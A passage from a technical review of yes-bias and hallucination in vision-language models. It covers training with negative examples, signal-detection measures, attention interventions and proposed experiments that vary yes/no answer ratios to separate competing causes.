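| Refusals of unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| LRV-Instruction | 73.9% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% |

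Training only on right images more than doubled the mirage rate. Similarly, LRV-Instruction's model had a specificity of 5% when trained only on positive examples. Training with blank images fixed the problem only for blank images. Training with wrong images of the same kind as the right one also taught the model to reject images of a different kind, but training with images of a different kind did not teach it to reject wrong images of the same kind.

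The row for unanswerable questions is the strongest evidence that the number of negatives alone isn't enough. The researchers attached the same refusal sentence to unanswerable questions about the right image. After this training, the model still answered 77% of questions about invalid images. This fits their formula, because a model may recognise an unanswerable question from its text without learning to check the image. Two further training runs gave similar results.

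It is less clear whether negatives need to be hard. Randomly chosen images worked as well as carefully chosen ones, which goes against the reasoning behind VaPR and targeted tuning. But the training images came from only ten fields, such as radiology and documents, so a random image would sometimes have come from the same field as the question. A random image also nearly always makes the question unanswerable, whereas a yes/no question about a random absent object may be too easy for the model to learn anything from.

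The calculation used for yes/no answers also gives a rough idea of what the model learned here, if we count answering as "yes" and a right image as a present object. For blank images, d′ rose from about 1.5 to nearly 4, so the model learned to recognise them. For wrong images of the same kind, d′ fell from about 2.5 to 1.7, while the criterion moved from −0.9 to +0.1. The lower mirage rate for these wrong images seems to come from a greater readiness to decline, which also explains why the model refused 22% of questions with the right image. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned model can avoid a mirage by describing the wrong picture without declining.

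Other results in the study support this reading. In a version with an extra training stage, the model declined 3.5% to 25% of the right images across four runs that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers adjusted the score of the word that begins a refusal so that two of the runs declined equally often, the mirage rates of those two runs differed by at most 2.7 percentage points. Instructing the untuned model to abstain when the image didn't support the question also cut its mirage rate to 7%, but the model then declined 38% of the questions it should have answered.

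## Tests that would separate the explanations and have not been run

Most experiments on yes-bias try to reduce it, either by changing the training data or by changing how a trained model answers. Success is weak evidence about where the bias came from.

### From cure to cause

Chan and colleagues reduce yes-bias by redistributing attention, but this doesn't rule out skewed training data as the cause. The data may have taught the model to attend that way, and Chan and colleagues themselves refer to "attention allocation patterns learnt during training". A bias caused by training data can be removed without changing the data. If a model favoured "yes" only because its training data had eight "yes" answers for every "no", subtracting ln 8 from its log-odds of "yes", as in the correction by Menon and colleagues, would remove the bias.

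Reducing yes-bias by adding negative examples does not show that a shortage of them caused the bias, because they would offset a yes-bias from any source.

All three explanations could also be true of one model, as steps in a single process. A language model might start with a slight bias toward answering "yes" to questions about pictures. Training on mostly affirmative answers would do little to make it use the image, so it might learn to leave most of its attention on the system tokens. It would then default to "yes" whenever the picture was unclear. Changing any one of these steps would reduce the bias, so separate experiments would each support a different explanation.

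Separating the links means measuring them in the same models. Let λ be a model's lean towards "yes" in log-odds, which is −c × d′, the logarithm of the implied ratio. A rough description is

λ = a ln(Y:N) + g b + m S

S = S₀ + k ln(Y:N)

where b is the original language model's lean on the same questions and S is the share of late-layer attention on the system tokens. The total effect of the training ratio is then a + mk. If a is near 1 and m is near 0, skewed answers cause the bias directly, as the log-odds formula says. If m and k are both large, the data cause it by changing the model's attention. If m is large and k is 0, attention matters but the training ratio isn't what shaped it. The real relationships may not be linear, but estimating these numbers would still say more than another successful cure.

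### Ratio, attention and the missing image

The most informative experiment would be to train the same model on several ratios of yes to no answers and, at each ratio, measure d′, the criterion, the attention on the system tokens and the model's answers when it is given no image. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no published test of this kind.

If skewed answers are the cause, λ should rise by about ln(Y:N), and d′ should stay the same. Without an image, the probability of "yes" should match its share of the training answers, so 80% at a ratio of 4:1 and 20% at 1:4. The probability is more useful than the yes-rate, which would be close to 100% at any ratio above 1:1. If the language model is the cause, its original bias toward "yes" should persist at every ratio, including an even one. Liu, Deng and Zach tested a single trained model without the image, so they couldn't distinguish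 these two explanations. If misplaced attention is the cause, λ should vary with the attention on the system tokens, even among models trained at the same ratio.

A related experiment would apply the attention intervention to a model tuned on balanced answers. No published test of this was found either, and Chan and colleagues used only released models. If skewed answers cause the bias, the balanced model should already be neutral, and the intervention should push it too far towards "no". If attention is the cause, the balanced model should still lean towards "yes" until the intervention corrects it, unless the balanced training also changed its attention. If the language model is the cause, the balanced model may keep some of its original lean towards "yes", and the intervention would offset this only by pushing every answer towards "no".

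A still better test would apply the intervention at every ratio. If the ratio acts through attention, λ should stop depending on the ratio once the intervention is on. If the intervention only pushes models towards "no" in general, every model should shift by a similar amount and the differences between ratios should remain. Chan and colleagues moved all of the late system attention at once and say they didn't systematically study partial transfers. Moving a quarter, half and three quarters of it would show whether the lean falls steadily as more attention is moved.

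### Changing only the ratio

No published test was found that varies the ratio of positive to negative questions while holding the number, wording and difficulty of the negatives fixed. Such a test is hard to design because, with a fixed number of negatives, changing the ratio also changes the total number of yes/no questions. The ratio experiment in *SVIT* had this problem.

One test is to train every model on the same images, questions and answers, and change only how much each answer counts in the loss. If the data has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a target yes-to-no ratio of r requires a weight of 2r/(1 + r) on "yes" and 2/(1 + r) on "no", which keeps the average weight at 1. For a ratio of 4, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4.

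If the frequency of answers matters, changing the weights should shift the criterion but not d′. If the problem is a shortage of statements that contradict the image, the weights should have little effect, because every model trains on the same contradicting statements. If the language model is the cause, changing the weights may still shift the criterion, but two language models with different initial biases should still differ at each setting. If attention is involved, its distribution should change along with the criterion even though the examples stay the same.

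### Captions first, questions later

In the recipe that *SVIT* follows, training on captions changes only the connector, leaving the image encoder and language model unchanged. Instruction tuning then changes both the connector and the language model. Researchers could ask the model yes/no questions between these two stages. A yes-bias at that point couldn't come from changes to the language model's weights or from a skew in the answers to image questions, because the model would not have trained on any such questions. Kuan and Lee's results with sound models trained only on descriptions suggest that this kind of training can produce a yes-bias.

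A fuller test would pair each of two caption sets, one ordinary and one with added true statements about missing objects, with each of two instruction sets, one skewed towards "yes" and one balanced. If only the frequency of answers matters, the captions should make little difference after instruction tuning. If models need training on statements about missing objects, the added statements should raise d′. If the language model is the cause, the bias towards "yes" should be much the same before and after the caption stage, whichever captions were used. A fault in the learned attention weights should appear only during instruction tuning, because the caption stage does not change those weights.

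Research on gender bias shows that the order of training data can matter. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models, switching some of them between the original data and a balanced version partway through. They measured how strongly the models preferred the label "man" to "woman" across 8,000 general photographs. This preference depended mostly on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Associations between gender and occupation changed more gradually, with the total time spent on balanced data, and the order hardly mattered.

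A general lean towards "yes" resembles CLIP's default preference for "man", which would make instruction tuning the decisive stage. Separate expectations for different kinds of question are more like CLIP's occupational associations and might survive a short period of balanced tuning. But CLIP doesn't generate answers, so the comparison may not hold.

### Starting from a different language model

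We found no published test that varies the language model's initial lean toward "yes" or "no" while keeping the image training the same. Suitable models exist, since *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that some text models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". But any two language models also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would start from one model and use a little text-only training to make two versions with opposite leans.

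*Represented but misread* suggests that a small set of training examples may be enough to change how a model answers, though not always in the intended way. The study fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter text model on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra items that labelled news texts as written by a person or an AI. The extra items improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages. Researchers would therefore have to measure the lean toward yes on the image questions themselves.

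Researchers could measure the text model's yes-bias before any image training by asking it questions such as "Is there a couch in the image?" *Represented but misread* offers a careful way to score the answers. It takes the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, counts different spellings of each answer together and averages over both orders of the options. Its main comparisons exclude any model that gives the two answers less than 30% of the total probability.

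If the language model causes yes-bias, two vision-language models built from text models that lean toward "yes" to different degrees should differ by about as much as the text models did. If skewed answers in the image training data cause it, that gap should shrink as the models train on more yes/no questions. If attention causes it, a text model's initial lean should matter only if it changes where the vision-language model attends.

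*NoLan* (2026) made a related comparison on POPE without varying the language model. It measured the distance between a vision-language model's output probabilities and those of its language model when given only the text. This distance was less than half as large when the vision-language model hallucinated as when it didn't. *NoLan* concludes that the language model has more influence during hallucinations. But an unclear image could produce the same pattern, since it would make the vision-language model less certain and so bring its output probabilities closer to the text-only ones.

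### Before and after the final stages of training

Wadhawan and colleagues ran part of this test by comparing yes/no answers before and after preference training. They show the counts only in a chart and don't report d′, so it isn't clear how much of the shift towards "no" came from better discrimination. They also balanced the yes/no questions and expanded the one-word answers into longer ones. A useful follow-up would use preference pairs with different ratios of "yes" to "no" and measure attention before and after training.

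For reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples to imitate, no published test was found. There is reason to expect a different effect. Suppose the input gives no evidence, a share p of the correct answers are "yes", and the model says "yes" with probability q. Its chance of being right is

q p + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Ordinary training teaches a model to say "yes" with the same probability that "yes" is the correct answer. Under reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, the best policy is to say "yes" every time that probability is above one half. With 60% "yes" answers, a model whose answers are sampled by probability would go from saying "yes" 60% of the time to saying it every time. If skewed data cause yes-bias, reinforcement learning on skewed questions should therefore increase the sampled yes-rate, while balanced questions should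 bring the criterion closer to neutral. If the cause is a language model trained to be agreeable, rewards based on people's preferences could increase the bias even with balanced questions. If the cause is attention, the bias should change only when the attention pattern does.

Studies of text models show why researchers should measure after every training stage. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gave the same items to each public checkpoint of several models and found that the final reinforcement-learning stage strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 tests. *Represented but misread* followed two models stage by stage and found that the change in their authorship judgments came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning on example conversations.

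### Larger and newer models

The ratio experiments used MiniGPT-4 or mPLUG-Owl, versions of LLaVA, and Qwen2-VL. Repeating them on larger and more recent models would show whether the effect of the ratio shrinks as models improve. The log-odds formula predicts that λ will follow the ratio at any size, but that a higher d′ will hide the effect on easy questions, so the test needs questions hard enough that strong models make errors. If the language model is the cause, the bias in newer vision-language models should vary with the text models they were built on. If attention is the cause, the bias should be weakest in models that waste the least attention.

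*Tinted Frames* (2026) shows that the choice of attention measure can affect the conclusion. In both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3, yes/no questions drew less attention to the relevant part of the image than open-ended questions did. But in Gemma 3, total attention to the image could be higher for yes/no questions, so researchers who measured only the total might reach opposite conclusions about the two models.

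Running these tests at a larger scale also takes more compute. *SVIT* reports that tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on a mixture of about 665,000 items took 21 hours on eight A100 processors, or 168 GPU-hours, so thirty such runs would take about 5,000 GPU-hours. For proprietary models, only the developers can vary the training data.

### A design with 30 runs

A smaller experiment could cover several of these tests at once by training two language models at five ratios, with three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 30 runs. *SVIT* reports that tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 80,000 items took less than an hour on eight A100s. At that rate, the 30 runs would take under 240 GPU-hours. This excludes evaluation and training a connector for each language model, though all 15 runs on a language model could share one.

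Each run would use the same 80,000 items, including 3,000 questions with the answer "yes" and 3,000 with the answer "no". Each question would appear with two pictures, one for each answer, so its wording would give no clue to the answer. The answers would be single words, and only their weights would change from run to run. The last three columns give the log-odds formula's predictions.

| Effective ratio (Y:N) | Weight on "yes" | Weight on "no" | Probability of "yes" without an image | Criterion at d′ = 2 | Yes-rate at d′ = 2 |
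|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 20% | +0.69 | 33% |
| 1:2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 33% | +0.35 | 42% |
| 1:1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 2:1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 67% | −0.35 | 58% |
| 4:1 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 80% | −0.69 | 67% |

The two language models should differ clearly in how strongly they lean toward "yes" on the test questions, ideally by 2 or more in log-odds. Researchers would test every finished model with and without the image, and with and without the attention intervention. These tests would require no further training.

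| Explanation | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Skewed training answers | λ barely changes with the ratio, or models trained at 1:1 lean strongly towards "yes" whichever language model they use |
| The language model | At each ratio, models built on the two language models have the same lean, both with and without the image |
| Misplaced attention | Biased and neutral models attend equally to the system tokens, and the intervention pushes both equally far towards "no" |

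If attention to the system tokens rose with the ratio, and the intervention removed the ratio's effect on λ, that would be good evidence that the training data affects the model's answers by changing its attention.

With POPE's 3,000 questions, the choice of questions would add an error of only about 0.03 to the criterion, while the predicted step between neighbouring ratios is 0.35. Differences between random seeds are a bigger concern. If seeds mattered as much here as in the study of declining by Ahmed and colleagues, λ would have a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 across otherwise identical runs, and the estimated effect of ln(Y:N) on λ would have a standard error of about 0.3 for each language model. Thirty runs could therefore distinguish the predicted effect of 1 from no effect, but not from an effect of 0.7.

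Any model that answers every question the same way would need a correction to its hit and false-alarm rates. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a study of refusals, uses a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of questions of each kind. With this correction, a model that said "yes" to all 3,000 POPE questions would have a d′ of 0 and a criterion of about −3.4.

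### Telling a token preference from a change in visual judgement

When an intervention makes a model answer "no" more often, the model may be using the picture better, or it may just be more inclined to answer "no" whatever the picture shows. Comparing the intervention with simply adding a constant to the score for "no" can help distinguish these explanations. The constant shifts the scores by the same amount on every question, so it can't change how the questions rank by strength of evidence for "yes". Any improvement beyond what the constant could achieve must therefore have another source.

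Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, made this kind of comparison for a different behaviour, declining to answer. They gave a version of LLaVA multiple-choice questions about images, with "Unanswerable" as one option. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many separate features, to find features linked to declining and to committing to an answer. They then changed the internal vector h to

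h′ = h + g α (v for declining − v for committing)

where each v is the combined direction of the selected features, α is the strength, and the gate g is between 0 and 1. The gate is larger when the features linked to declining are already active. For comparison, they simply added a constant to the score for "Unanswerable".

| Intervention | Strength | Unanswerable questions right | Answerable questions right |
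|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.2% | 37.5% |
| Plain shift | 1 | 43.3% | 31.2% |
| Steering | 3 | 44.8% | 33.4% |
| Plain shift | 2 | 53.8% | 29.4% |
| Steering | 7 | 54.4% | 29.5% |

At the milder settings, steering does better on both kinds of question, which suggests that it does more than make the model more likely to decline. At the stronger settings, the two methods perform almost identically. The main comparison in *Dr. No* makes steering's lead look larger because it uses a shift of 1, which gives a harmonic mean of the two accuracies of 36.3, against 38.7 for the best steering setting. A shift of 2 reaches 38.0, which is at the lower edge of the 95% interval for steering.

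The results also depend on why a question can't be answered. When the correct option was missing from the list, the model got both versions of a question right 37.5% of the time with the plain shift and 30.2% with steering. Steering's apparent large lead on questions that don't fit the image is doubtful. The unmodified model declined 78.1% of those questions, but the reported rate with the smallest shift towards declining was 56.3%. A shift in that direction can't make a model decline less often, so the two figures probably come from different setups.

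Even a real advantage for steering wouldn't prove that it improves the model's visual perception. The gate strengthens the steering on questions where the model already shows signs of uncertainty, so steering may help the model use information it already had.

Rewording the answer is another check, because a preference for a particular word should disappear when the word changes. Hasanov and colleagues replaced "Unanswerable" with two other phrases and report that steering improved the harmonic mean by 3.3 to 3.6 points with every wording. But for "The image does not provide enough information", the published means don't match the published accuracies, which give a harmonic mean that falls from 38.4 to 36.4 with steering. Unless the accuracies are misprinted, the benefit depends on the wording.

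Chan and colleagues didn't compare their attention intervention with a simple shift in the criterion for answering yes, but the formulas for d′ and the criterion can be used to estimate the effect of such a shift. On NaturalBench, a shift giving the same yes-rate as the intervention would have reached about 67.9% accuracy, while the intervention reached only 66.0%. The intervention therefore shows no sign of improving visual judgement on NaturalBench, though on POPE's adversarial split it did better than a change of criterion alone could.

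A direct test would record the log-odds of "yes" for every question, with and without the intervention. Researchers could then calculate how often a question whose right answer is "yes" gets higher log-odds than one whose right answer is "no". A uniform shift in the log-odds would not change this figure, so a rise would show that the model had become better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. Repeating the questions with the options "present" and "absent" would show whether the effect depends on the words "yes" and "no".
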